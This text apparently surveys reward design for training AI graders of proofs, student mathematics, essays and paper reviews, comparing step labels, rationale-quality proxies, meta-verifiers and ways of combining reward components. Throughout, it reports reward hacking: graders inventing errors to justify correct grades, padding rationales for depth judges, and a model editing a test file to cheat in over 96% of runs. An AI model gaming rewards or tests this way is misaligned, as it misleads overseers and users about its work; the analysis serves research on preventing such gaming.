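When a proof contains a minor sign error followed by a fatal gap, first-error labels reward a grader that flags only the sign error and give nothing to one that flags only the gap. $F_1$ over both errors gives the two graders the same score, because it counts a minor slip and a fatal flaw equally.

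A grader that treats every slip as serious will also reject good work. In Kong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of them it had penalised something minor, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation. Training on first-error labels doesn't necessarily encourage this, since annotators can be told to ignore minor slips, but doing so requires them to judge severity.

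For proofs, the first fatal error looks like a better target than the first error of any kind. The argument about inherited errors still applies, because everything after a fatal step depends on that step. However, identifying the fatal error takes more expert time and a harder judgement. In a calculation, a wrong sign in step 2 usually makes the answer wrong, so the two schemes will mostly agree, and first-error labels take less work.

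Reading a solution to the end also helps to locate its first error. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, to use the later steps as well as the earlier ones. It identified the wrong step in 15.7% of cases with the later steps and 37.6% without them. The researchers attribute much of the difference to detours, which are steps that seem odd at first but later turn out to be useful.

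Even labelling only the first error takes a lot of expert work. Zheng and colleagues employed annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics and gave them reference solutions. Up to five annotators worked on each solution, three of them had to agree, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement. Annotators evidently found it harder to agree on where a solution first goes wrong than to agree that it has no errors. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that the team kept, the first three annotators agreed on 47.8% of the flawed ones and 80.1% of the error-free ones.

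### Training on step labels

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues avoided human annotation by using Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A language model wrote each proof in ordinary prose, with a formal version of each step. Lean checked the formal steps in order, and the first step to fail marked the first error. A second model filtered out failures that came only from the formal syntax. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps.

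They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these proofs with GRPO and the reward described above. The share of test proofs in which it labelled every step correctly rose from 48.2% to 74.7%. The same training on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, raised it to 60.3%. Training the model to solve mathematics problems instead left it at 48.3%, so practice at solving didn't teach it to find errors.

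On ProcessBench the order was reversed. The model trained on Lean's labels scored 74.9, barely above its starting score of 74.3, while the one trained on human labels scored 83.0. One likely reason is that the two sets of labels are based on different definitions of an error. Lean's labels can mark a true but poorly justified step as wrong, whereas ProcessBench does so only if the gap affects the validity of the solution. A grader trained to locate errors also learns the definition of an error used in its labels.

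The Lean labels are also noisy. Claude Opus 5 checked a sample of flagged steps from the unfiltered data without seeing the labels, and the team removed the types of error that were mostly formalities. Even in the two largest types they kept, Claude judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. A grader that correctly accepts such a step loses reward, though training still helped a good deal on the harder tests.

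Generating labels automatically is cheaper, but the labels can be worse. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low ProcessBench score for a model trained on such pseudo-labels. Gadetsky and colleagues had more success without any labels. They used a language model's own probabilities to score how plausible each error position is, and trained an adapted copy of the same model to choose positions with high scores. This was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than using the original model directly as a judge. Because they scored many solutions together, the plausibility score could become misleadingly high when every solution received the same error position, so they had to add a correction.

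Reinforcement learning on step labels adds less when supervised fine-tuning has already taught the task. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's analyses. They then applied GRPO on difficult cases that the fine-tuned model sometimes got wrong, with a reward of 1 for judging a step correctly. GRPO raised the model's ProcessBench score from 72.3 to 74.3.

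### Correcting student mathematics

In *Teaching LLMs for Step-Level Automatic Math Correction via Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) present StepAMC, a model that marks each line of a student's solution. It reads the question and the solution so far, then judges whether the latest step is correct. They started from a fine-tuned model and trained it with PPO, adding a supervised loss to keep it focused on choosing between the two labels, and a reward network to turn the binary label into a continuous score.

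About 42,000 steps came from PRM800K and about 22,000 from another dataset, and about a tenth of each set was held out for testing. The $F_1$ scores below treat correct steps as the positive class. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

| Training | PRM800K steps | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.85 | 72.97 |
| PPO | 73.84 | 71.89 |
| DPO | 79.28 | 79.51 |
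| StepAMC | 81.69 | 83.09 |
| StepAMC with a binary reward | 72.82 | 68.55 |

Ordinary PPO improved the fine-tuned model little or not at all, while the full method gained about 9 to 10 points. The gain disappeared when the reward was binary. On the PRM800K steps, the binary-reward version caught 89% of the wrong steps but accepted only 63% of the correct ones. Li and colleagues argue that a continuous reward captures partial errors. However, the reward network learned from the same binary labels, so it had no direct information about how wrong a step was. The continuous reward may have helped simply by making PPO more stable.

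Li and colleagues found no suitable set of real step-by-step student work, so all of this data comes from solutions written by language models. They also balanced the numbers of correct and wrong steps, which makes the results look better than they would in a classroom. On the PRM800K steps, StepAMC caught 82% of wrong steps and accepted 81% of correct ones. At those rates, if only one step in ten were wrong, about two thirds of the steps it flagged would be correct, and students would soon stop taking its flags seriously.

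### Step-by-step critique without step labels

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve problems and grade itself as it goes. After each step, the model writes a short critique and a score of 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. During RL there are no step labels. The critique reward depends only on the last score, $s_T$, and on whether the final answer is in fact correct, $z$:

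$$r_{\text{crit}} = \mathbf{1}[s_T = z]$$

GRPO applies this reward only to the text of the critiques, so it doesn't directly change how the model solves the problem. Good intermediate judgements are meant to help the model judge its final answer.

The fair comparison is with the same RL training without the critique reward. GPT-5-mini supplied the step labels for this test.

| | Without critique reward | With critique reward |
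|---|---|---|
| Steps flagged as wrong | 11% | 23% |
| Wrong steps caught | 31.6% | 57.3% |
| Correct steps accepted | 93.9% | 85.1% |
| Balanced F1 | 46.4 | 67.4 |

With the critique reward, the share of steps the model flagged came closer to the roughly 19% that GPT-5-mini labelled wrong. But the right number of flags can still be on the wrong steps. The model catches many more errors with this reward, but its flags are a little less reliable. In Xu and colleagues' counts over all five test sets, about 49% of the flags fell on steps that GPT-5-mini also labelled wrong, down from 57% without the reward.

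The 19% is uncertain. On one of the five test sets, GPT-5-mini labelled 19.2% of the steps wrong, while Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, labelled only 10.1% wrong. The trained model flagged 24.3%, more than twice as many as it should have if Claude's labels are right. Balanced F1 hardly changed with Claude's labels, from 71.0 to 71.4, because it averages the accuracy on correct and wrong steps regardless of how common each kind is. Xu and colleagues also trained only one small model with one random seed.

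A correct final answer is weak evidence that the steps are correct, especially on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with correct final answers, but in 51.8% of such solutions from Omni-MATH. On problems like those in Omni-MATH, the model would often receive the critique reward for approving a correct answer reached through faulty steps, whatever it had said about those steps.

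### The right step for the wrong reason

The location component corrects the grade component's mistake about B, but it doesn't check the explanation of the error. A fifth rollout that names step 2 and claims that dividing $3x$ by $x$ gives $3x^2$ would earn the same reward of 1 as A. The student would look at the right line but learn something false about it, and wouldn't be told that $x$ could be zero.

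Such matches can also be luck. A four-step solution has only five possible answers, including "no error", and a grader that has learned where errors usually occur can guess correctly more than one time in five without understanding the errors. Lucky guesses are rarer on longer submissions, but comparing step numbers cannot detect a false explanation. To detect one, the reward has to depend on what the grader wrote about the step.

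## Rewarding the reasoning behind the grade

A program can compare a grade or a step number with an expert's, but two good rationales for the same grade may not share a sentence. Developers therefore have to decide what makes a rationale good before they can reward it. Most want a thorough and accurate examination of the submission, a quality they often call reasoning depth. There is no agreed way to measure this quality, so reward functions use proxies. A bad rationale can score well on any of these proxies. The examples below concern the student who divided $x^2 = 3x$ by $x$ and lost the solution $x = 0$.

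| Stand-in | What earns a high score | A bad rationale that earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Many words | Four paragraphs that retell the solution and never mention zero |
| Required structure | Every expected heading or phrase | A summary, a list of errors and a grade, with an invented error in the list |
| Coverage of criteria | A comment on every point in the rubric | "Method adequate, algebra adequate, completeness adequate" |
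| A judge's opinion of depth | Text that another model finds searching | A confident, technical attack on step 3, which follows correctly from step 2 |
| Soundness | Only true and well-supported claims | "Step 1 copies the equation correctly" |

Length makes a poor reward on its own, because a grader can always write more. Requiring a fixed structure at least helps the reward function find the score, which is why Shao and colleagues give their proof grader no reward unless its output contains a set opening phrase and a boxed score. But a grader quickly learns to meet such a requirement, and meeting it then no longer separates good rationales from bad ones.

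The model's own confidence is another stand-in, and it takes almost no compute, but it did slightly worse than random selection when Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested it in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*. The task was to pick the best answer to a prompt, and they sampled several pieces of reasoning for each prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Keeping the one whose words the model had assigned the highest probability led to the right choice 65.4% of the time, compared with 67.2% for keeping one at random and 78.6% for keeping the one that a separate reward model scored as most coherent.

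### Covering the right points

To measure coverage, a developer needs a list of the points a good rationale would make. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, took theirs from experts' explanations of which of two answers to the same prompt was better. They split each explanation into separate reasons and counted how many a model's rationale contained. Each of the model's reasons could match only one of the expert's, so a vague remark couldn't earn credit several times.

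In one of their examples, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred response B and made four points: response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the length limit, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose B, but o3's rationale matched three of the four points and o3-mini's matched none. o3-mini credited B for its emoji, its clear labels and a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, but it did not count the characters.

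For training, they turned this comparison into a reward that also depends on the order of the reasons. If the expert gave $n$ reasons, it is

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} P_k \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{reason } k \text{ matches}]$$

where $P_k$ is the share of the model's first $k$ reasons that match one of the expert's. Suppose the expert gave two reasons. A model that lists both first earns 1, while one that puts two irrelevant reasons before them earns 0.42. Irrelevant reasons after the last match cost nothing, however, so the reward discourages burying the main point but not padding the end.

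A rubric can also supply the list, but a grader can comment on every criterion without saying anything about the submission. The essay study *Beyond Score Prediction* uses a checklist of 166 yes/no items on four qualities: coverage, evidence from the essay, faithfulness to it, and safety. The researchers scored real teachers' comments, improved versions approved by experts, and those improved versions paired with the wrong essay.

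| Feedback | Overall | Coverage | Evidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' comments | 0.694 | 0.463 | 0.668 | 0.849 |
| Improved comments | 0.969 | 0.974 | 0.939 | 0.994 |
| Improved comments, wrong essay | 0.379 | 0.507 | 0.108 | 0.318 |

On coverage alone, comments about another student's essay beat the teachers' comments about the right one. Evidence and faithfulness exposed the swap.

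### Checking whether the claims hold

Soundness is harder to score, because someone or something has to check each claim. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, do this for judges that compare two answers, but most of the method would also work for grading one. A language model first splits the rationale into claims and records which claims rest on which. A second model then gives each claim $j$ two scores between 0 and 1: $g_j$ for how well the evidence supports it, and $\ell_j$ for how well it follows from earlier claims. The validity of the claim is the lowest product among the claim itself and everything it rests on:

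$$q_j = \min_{h} \; g_h \ell_h$$

where $h$ runs over those claims. Suppose rollout B invents an error in step 3, and this claim scores 0.1. B then concludes from it that the final answer is wrong. The conclusion is true, but its validity can't exceed 0.1 because it rests on an invention.

The soundness score is built from the weakest claim about each criterion. A criterion that the rationale never mentions counts as fully sound, so a grader could do well by writing very little. Sun and colleagues therefore also score coverage. A model that hasn't seen the rationale lists up to six important issues, and the grader earns credit for each one it addresses with valid claims. A third score measures whether the valid claims are enough to support the verdict. The overall quality is the geometric mean of the three:

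$$Q = (S_{\text{sound}} \cdot S_{\text{cover}} \cdot S_{\text{support}})^{1/3}$$

A rationale that addresses none of the important issues scores zero, even if it is perfectly sound. An ordinary average would still give it at least a third of the marks.

They used this score to choose training examples for SFT and DPO, not as a GRPO reward. To test whether the trained judges attended to the evidence, they edited one of the two answers so that an important issue changed. On a Llama model, training raised the share of rationales that took account of the change from 64.5% to 88.9%. The share that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1%. This result is more convincing than a high score for quality, because stock phrases about the original answer would fail the test. But the researchers caution that a sound rationale may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

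### DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier

Shao and colleagues had a model learn to check rationales from expert ratings. They trained their proof grader as follows:

1. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for a proof, and a language model wrote proofs for them. Experts graded a sample.
2. They trained a grader by RL with two components multiplied together: the format requirement, which pays 1 or 0, and the distance reward for the grade.
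3. This left the loophole that rollout B exploits: the right grade earned the full reward even if the reported problems did not exist.
4. Experts rated a set of the grader's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported problems existed and justified the grade.
5. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned by RL to predict these ratings.
6. The meta-verifier's rating became a third component in the grader's reward:

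$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

On held-out proofs, the average quality score of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Its grades remained as accurate as before, which suggests that checking the analyses did not make grading worse. The quality scores came from the meta-verifier, the model that the grader had just been trained to satisfy, so successful training should raise them even if experts saw little improvement. Only new expert ratings could show how much the analyses really improved.

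The meta-verifier's instructions also leave a gap, because an analysis that reports no errors counts as reasonable even if the proof is obviously wrong. An analysis that does report errors gets 0 if all of them are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are genuine, it gets 1, or 0.5 if its wording is inaccurate or its grade doesn't fit the errors.

These rules give the results below for the four gradings of the student's answer. C's rating assumes that the meta-verifier marks a grade of 0 as too harsh for the error in step 2.

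| Rollout | Grade | Error it reports | Score reward | Meta-verifier | Product | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | Step 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1.52 |
| B | 0.5 | An invented error in step 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.18 |
| C | 0 | Step 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.51 |
| D | 1 | None | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.17 |

The new component works as intended, moving B from joint first to last. But D, which missed the error and passed the answer as correct, receives twice the reward of C, which found the error. Training would also reinforce D slightly. This can happen only when the correct grade is 0.5. If the error were fatal, D's score reward would be zero, and so would the product.

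Kong and colleagues avoid the gap by having their meta-verifier compare each analysis with an expert's annotations, which show what the grader missed. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) applies meta-verification to graders of images, but requires an explanation only when the grader rejects the image, so there is no explanation to check when the grader wrongly accepts one.

Shao and colleagues look for missed errors by having the grader read each new proof many times. The meta-verifier then runs several checks on each analysis that reports a problem, and the majority result decides whether the analysis is valid. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade are valid, the proof gets that grade. If no reported problem is confirmed, the proof gets a 1. The researchers send unclear cases to experts or discard them. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic grades replaced human grades entirely,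 and the researchers report that the two agreed well in spot checks by experts. Repeated reading helps catch errors that the grader finds only occasionally, but if the grader never notices a certain kind of error, the faulty proof gets a 1 and goes back into the training data as a good one.

### ReviewRL: a judge of depth

Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to review research papers and rate them from 1 to 10. After SFT on long example reviews, they tried RL with a reward for the rating and the format. With $s$ as the human reviewers' average rating and $\hat{s}$ as the model's, the rating reward was

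$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(s-\hat{s})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and falls smoothly as the gap grows, at a rate set by $\sigma$. The reviews that came out of this training were generic, with little analysis or useful advice.

They therefore added a judge, a 14-billion-parameter model that compared each new review with a reference review on accuracy, completeness, detail, comparison with related work, constructiveness and clarity. It gave a score of 1 if it judged the new review better and 0 otherwise, and this score made up half the reward. They evaluated the results with a different, larger model, which rated reviews of 472 papers from 1 to 5 on several qualities.

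| Training | Analytical depth | Useful advice | Correct claims | No invented content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.99 | 3.97 | 4.18 | 4.15 |
| RL without the judge | 3.96 | 3.90 | 4.17 | 4.18 |
| RL with the judge | 4.18 | 4.12 | 4.52 | 4.62 |

RL on the rating and format barely changed the quality of the written reviews compared with SFT, while adding the judge improved all four qualities. The full system's ratings were also better than SFT's, with mean squared error falling from 2.829 to 2.585 and rank correlation with human ratings rising from 0.335 to 0.634.

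It is less clear that the gain in "depth" is really depth. The training judge had instructions to consider the level of detail, and the model's outputs grew longer early in training, so the evaluating model may partly have rewarded length. Zeng and colleagues also observe that systems that do well on one quality tend to do well on all of them, and conclude that good reviewing takes many skills at once. But the evaluating model's scores may instead all reflect one overall impression.

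Depth also depends on what the grader can read. The grader normally receives material from related papers along with the paper under review. Without this material, the fully trained grader's depth score fell from 4.18 to 4.04, about two thirds as much as it fell when the judge was left out.

### RLAES: a checklist for feedback

*Beyond Score Prediction* presents RLAES, a system that writes feedback on an essay and then scores it. Its reward is the share of 166 checklist items that the feedback satisfies, minus a penalty for error in the score. Checking every item with a language model at every step would make training take about 12 times as long as training on the score alone. RLAES therefore checks the feedback every 30 steps and continues checking only while the average checklist score is 0.8 or below, so training takes about twice as long as it would on the score alone.

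| Training | Agreement with human scores (QWK) | Feedback quality |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on scores | 0.784 | No feedback |
| RL on scores | 0.802 | 0.561 |
| RL on scores and feedback | 0.803 | 0.840 |

The feedback reward cost nothing in scoring accuracy, and the 9-billion-parameter model's feedback reached about the same quality as GPT-5.5's, at 0.833.

Under RL on scores alone, feedback quality fell unsteadily from its starting value of 0.698. On one essay question, it first rose from 0.640 to 0.702, then fell to 0.433. The researchers suggest that the model at first used the feedback to work out the score, then learned to score the essay directly without it. Another experiment supports this explanation. A model trained to output only a score agreed with human graders almost exactly as well (0.8036) as one that also wrote feedback (0.8043). So after this kind of training, the text before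 the grade may have little to do with how the model arrives at the grade. If so, rewarding feedback makes it more useful to students without making the grade more accurate.

The improvement in feedback looks real, though its size is uncertain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied the checklist during training and GPT-5.5 applied it in the test, so the model didn't simply learn to score well with one judge. But both judges used the same checklist, and the model may have learned to satisfy its items in ways that don't help students. In a separate check, checklist scoring agreed with an experienced human evaluator on which feedback was better in 40 of 43 pairs of similar length. This is good evidence that the checklist works on ordinary feedback, but it may be less reliable on feedback from a model trained to satisfy it.

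### EDIT: following the grader's belief

*EDIT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the grader's expected mark as it writes its rationale, rather than having a judge read the rationale during RL. After each step of the rationale, *EDIT* adds the words that would introduce the final mark and records the probability that the model assigns to every possible mark. The expected mark after step $k$, $\hat{m}_k$, is the average of the possible marks weighted by these probabilities.

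In one example, a question is worth four marks. The grader correctly credits two points in the student's answer, then rejects two more because the wording differs from the mark scheme, and gives 2. Its estimate moves away from the correct mark at the step where it rejects those two points, which shows where the rationale went wrong.

The first stage of training, EDIT-SFT, uses this signal to repair faulty rationales. The model rewrites the step that caused the error, using a checklist based on the mark scheme, and then continues from there. If at least one continuation reaches the correct mark, the repaired rationale becomes a training example. The repair failed for 62.8% of the incorrect gradings in a set of biology answers, so the training examples over-represent mistakes that are easy to fix.

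The second stage, EDIT-RL, adds a penalty to the usual distance reward. For a rationale of $T$ steps, a question worth $M$ marks and a correct mark $m^*$, it is

$$r_{\text{belief}} = -\frac{1}{M T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \max\left(0,\; |\hat{m}_k - m^*| - \beta\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a tolerance that leaves room for small doubts. Suppose the correct mark is 3 out of 4 and the tolerance is 1. A grader whose belief moves from 2.8 to 1.0 and back to 3.0 strays one mark beyond the tolerance at one of three steps, so it loses $1/12$, or 0.083, before weighting. The formula penalises distance from the correct mark, not movement as such, so a belief that stayed at 1.0 throughout would lose more.

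The researchers tested the method on public Chinese exam data in history, geography and physics, and on private data from British science exams. All the questions in these results were new to the models.

| Training | Public exam data (QWK) | Biology (QWK) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.727 | 0.524 |
| GRPO on the mark | 0.689 | 0.535 |
| EDIT-SFT | 0.781 | 0.548 |
| EDIT-SFT, then GRPO on the mark | Not reported | 0.560 |
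| EDIT-SFT, then EDIT-RL | 0.794 | 0.575 |

On the public data, agreement rose from 0.727 to 0.794, with 0.054 of the gain coming from SFT and only 0.013 from RL. The fairest test of the belief penalty is against ordinary GRPO from the same starting point. Over three training runs, the penalty added 0.021 in biology and 0.012 in history, though the history result could be due to chance. Without EDIT-SFT first, the penalty did worse than ordinary GRPO on the biology questions, at 0.518 against 0.535. The penalty seems to modestly improve a grader that already reasons fairly well.

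Wu and colleagues also checked whether their graders followed the mark scheme. They edited the scheme so that the correct mark changed by a known amount, then measured how far each grader's response to the edit was from the correct one, where 0 is perfect. The average error fell from 0.412 before training to 0.285 after EDIT-SFT, then rose slightly to 0.297 after EDIT-RL. Repairing the rationales made the grader more responsive to the mark scheme, but all the graders still responded poorly when the edit changed the total number of marks.

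A belief near the correct mark doesn't guarantee a good rationale either. A grader that settles on the right mark in its first sentence can write anything after that without being penalised. If B expected to give 0.5 from the start, the error it invented in step 3 would not lower its reward.

### Depth scores for the four gradings

Suppose a developer asks a language model to rate the depth of the four gradings from 0 to 1, without telling it where the real error is. A says only that step 2 divides by $x$, which could be zero, so the solution $x = 0$ is missing. That is all the student needs to know, but it takes one sentence. B goes through every step and ends with a long, technical objection to step 3. C explains the division by zero in a full paragraph, and D offers a line of praise. A judge impressed by length could produce these scores:

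| Rollout | Rationale | Depth score | Advantage from depth alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct and brief | 0.6 | −0.09 |
| B | Long, with an invented error | 0.9 | +1.03 |
| C | Correct and fairly long | 0.8 | +0.65 |
| D | Short, with no error reported | 0.2 | −1.59 |

The judge may score B highly because it discusses all four steps and uses mathematical terms, which can pass for careful work, rather than because it is long. If the judge doesn't solve the equation itself, it can't detect that the objection to step 3 is false. Its scores are still of some use, since they rank C above D. But as the only reward, they would reinforce B most and push the grader slightly away from A, the only rollout that gives the right mark for the right reason.

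## Adding, multiplying and gating the components

Each of the four gradings of $x^2 = 3x$ now has three scores: one for how close the grade is to the expert's, one for naming the right step, and one for depth, from the judge that overrated B's invented error. GRPO needs a single reward per rollout. The simplest way to get one is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_g r_g + w_\ell r_\ell + w_d r_d$$

where $r_g$, $r_\ell$ and $r_d$ are the scores for grade, location and depth, and each $w$ is a weight. The table gives the sum with every weight set to 1, and again with weights of 0.5 for grade, 0.2 for location and 0.3 for depth.

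| Rollout | Grade | Location | Depth | Equal weights | Weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right grade, right step | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.88 |
| B: right grade, invented error | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.77 |
| C: too harsh, right step | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.69 |
| D: too lenient, no error found | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.31 |

Both sums put A first and D last, but they rank B and C differently. With equal weights, C ranks higher because it gains a whole point for naming the right step and loses only half a point for its harsh grade. The other weights put B ahead, even though they look sensible in giving the grade the most weight. C now loses 0.25 for its harsh grade, while B loses only 0.2 for naming the wrong step. In general, B ranks above C whenever $0.5w_g + 0.1w_d > w_\ell$.

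When the components are added, a gain in any one can make up for a loss in any other, at a rate set by the weights. With the second set of weights, a grader that names the wrong step can recover all the reward it loses by raising its depth score by two thirds of a point. If the depth judge gives higher scores to long technical prose, raising the depth score may be easier than finding the mistake.

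### When a sum goes wrong

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs on small budgets, describes this happening to a model that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. The reward added a score for the answer to a score for how well the retrieved text supported it, then subtracted penalties for excessive, repeated and malformed searches. By step 1,000 the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but the share of held-out questions the model answered exactly right had fallen to 19.9%, from about 26.8% early in training. The model could earn the support score and avoid the search penalties whether or not its answer was right.

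A penalty can cause the same problem. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a recommendation model to write queries, with a penalty for long reasoning added to the quality reward. At first, quality reached 72.8% while the median reasoning shrank to 6 tokens. With more training, the model almost stopped reasoning and quality dropped to 64.8%, slightly below where it had started. Training on the quality reward alone had ended at 73.2%.

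Still, many additive rewards work. *CEDAR-GRPO* adds three scores for a model that infers explanations: whether the answer is right, whether the reasoning covers the evidence, and whether it links evidence and explanation in the right direction. Adding either of the last two, the process scores, to correctness improved average accuracy, and adding both improved it more. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 52.1% with all three scores, against 50.3% and 50.2% with one process score left out.

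The difference probably depends on how easily a model can earn the extra scores without doing the main task. Covering the relevant evidence is most of the work of finding an explanation, whereas citing a retrieved passage is easy even when the answer is wrong. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) found a similar imbalance in generated programs, where scores for format and syntax rose quickly and levelled off while the score for passing tests stayed low and noisy. If the judge scoring a grader's depth doesn't know where the error is, the depth score seems more like the citation score than the evidence score, because the grader could earn it without finding the error.

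### Keeping correctness on top

A developer who wants to keep a sum can choose weights so that the other components never outrank a better grade. Let $\delta$ be the smallest difference in $r_g$ between a better and a worse grade, and let each auxiliary component $a_k$ have weight $w_k$. A rollout with the better grade leads by at least $w_g\delta$. At worst, it has the lowest possible score on every auxiliary component and its rival has the highest. It stays ahead even then if

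$$\sum_k w_k\left(\max a_k - \min a_k\right) < w_g\,\delta$$

In other words, the largest combined gain from the auxiliary components must be smaller than the smallest gain from a better grade.

In the example, the grade reward moves in steps of 0.5. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, a better grade adds at least 0.25 to the total, but the other components can add as much as 0.5, so the condition fails. If the weights sum to 1 and the auxiliary scores run from 0 to 1, the grade needs a weight above two thirds. Weights of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 meet the condition and give totals of 0.94 for A, 0.84 for B, 0.62 for C and 0.38 for D.

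The condition becomes impractical on fine scales. For marks out of 100, $\delta$ is 0.01, so the weight on the grade must exceed 0.99, which leaves almost nothing for location or depth. Protecting only gaps of ten marks or more is more realistic and requires a weight of about 0.91.

*Structured Q&A Reasoning for Language Models* (Jamwal and Bhat, 2026), a Stanford student project, applies the condition to a model that solves arithmetic problems. A correct answer scores 1, good format adds 0.1, and penalties for structure and length subtract at most 0.2. A judge of the reasoning adds between $-\lambda$ and $+\lambda$. The worst correct solution therefore gets $0.9 - \lambda$ and the best incorrect one $0.1 + \lambda$, so every correct solution scores higher than every incorrect one if $\lambda$ is below 0.4.

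Training remained stable at all three values of $\lambda$ tested within that limit. On a number puzzle called Countdown, accuracy was 59.9% without the judge and between 60.1% and 62.3% with it. On school word problems, it was 41.5% without the judge and between 40.8% and 42.6% with it. These results come from one seed on a model with half a billion parameters, and the Countdown test had only 50 problems, so the judge may have added nothing, though it did no obvious harm.

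The condition compares individual rollouts, not average rewards, so accuracy can fall even though no rollout with a worse grade ever outscores one with a better grade. Suppose the weights are 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, and a grader learns a writing habit that raises its depth score from 0.4 to 0.8. The habit adds 0.06 to the reward every time. Getting the grade wrong by one step lowers the reward by 0.35, so the habit still raises the average reward if it spoils the grade on one submission in six.

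The condition also ranks B above C, whatever scores the depth judge gives them. A developer who cares more about finding the mistake would have to give error location priority instead.

### Products

Multiplying the three scores gives A 0.6, C 0.4, and both B and D zero. B gets no reward for its correct grade or its 0.9 for depth because it named the wrong step. Under multiplication, a high score on one component cannot make up for a zero on another. When all the scores are above zero, doubling one still makes up for halving another.

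Products also don't need weights, because doubling one component doubles every rollout's reward, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the change. The drawback is that the reward is often zero. B and D both score zero even though only B got the grade right, and if none of the rollouts named the right step, the whole group would score zero and the model would learn nothing from that submission.

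*SCOPE-RL* (2026), which trains models to solve problems, uses a softer product whose penalty factors stay above zero. It multiplies the reward by $1 - \lambda_k r_k$ for each kind of bad step, where $r_k$ is the share of steps of that kind and $\lambda_k$ is less than 1. In the four gradings, a wrong location could similarly multiply the reward by $1 - \lambda$ instead of by zero. B would then get $0.9(1-\lambda)$, which would still exceed C's 0.4 if $\lambda$ were below about 0.56. This version requires choosing $\lambda$, which is much like choosing a weight, a decision the plain product avoids.

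*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) compared training models on the sum and on the product of two scores: whether the output passes a test, and a second model's estimate of how likely the output is to have come from a set of demonstrations. The sum and the product worked about equally well for fixing bugs in programs, but the product did much better in a version of Countdown where the model could cheat by editing the test file. When the second model, called the discriminator, gives a cheating solution a very low score, the solution still keeps its point for passing the test under a sum, but loses nearly all its reward under a product. The model cheated about 1% of the time when trained with the product, compared with over 96% when trained on the test result alone.

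So multiplying components is most useful when a model can game one of them but another can detect it. This happens in B, where the depth judge accepts the invented error as real, but the comparison with the expert's step shows that it isn't.

Shao and colleagues multiply all the components in the reward for their proof grader, but the model that writes the proofs gets a mixture. It writes a proof and then an assessment of that proof, including a grade. Provided the format is right, the reward is

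$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

$R_{\text{proof}}$ is the trained grader's mark for the proof, $R_{\text{score}}$ measures how close the model's own grade is to that mark, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. If $R_{\text{meta}}$ is 1 in every case, the rewards are as follows.

| Proof | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
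| Complete (1) | 1 | 1.00 |
| Complete (1) | 0 | 0.76 |
| Minor errors (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors (0.5) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw (0) | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw (0) | 1 | 0 |

The product inside the formula makes sense because a self-assessment needs both an accurate grade and real reasons for it. The sum outside it is just as important, because if the reward multiplied everything together, a failed proof would earn zero whatever the model wrote about it, and the model would gain nothing by admitting the flaw. These weights also satisfy the dominance condition, because a proof that is half a mark better earns 0.38 more, while the self-assessment adds at most 0.24, so a model can't increase its total reward by writing a worse proof and describing its faults well.

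### Gates

A gate pays one component only after another reaches a threshold. Suppose location and depth count only if the grade is exactly right. A keeps its 2.6 and B its 1.9, while C and D get only the 0.5 for their grades. The advantages under the four rules are:

| Rollout | Equal weights | Weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | Product | Gate on the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.00 | +1.01 | +1.35 | +1.35 |
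| B | +0.03 | +0.50 | −0.96 | +0.58 |
| C | +0.59 | +0.13 | +0.58 | −0.96 |
| D | −1.63 | −1.64 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

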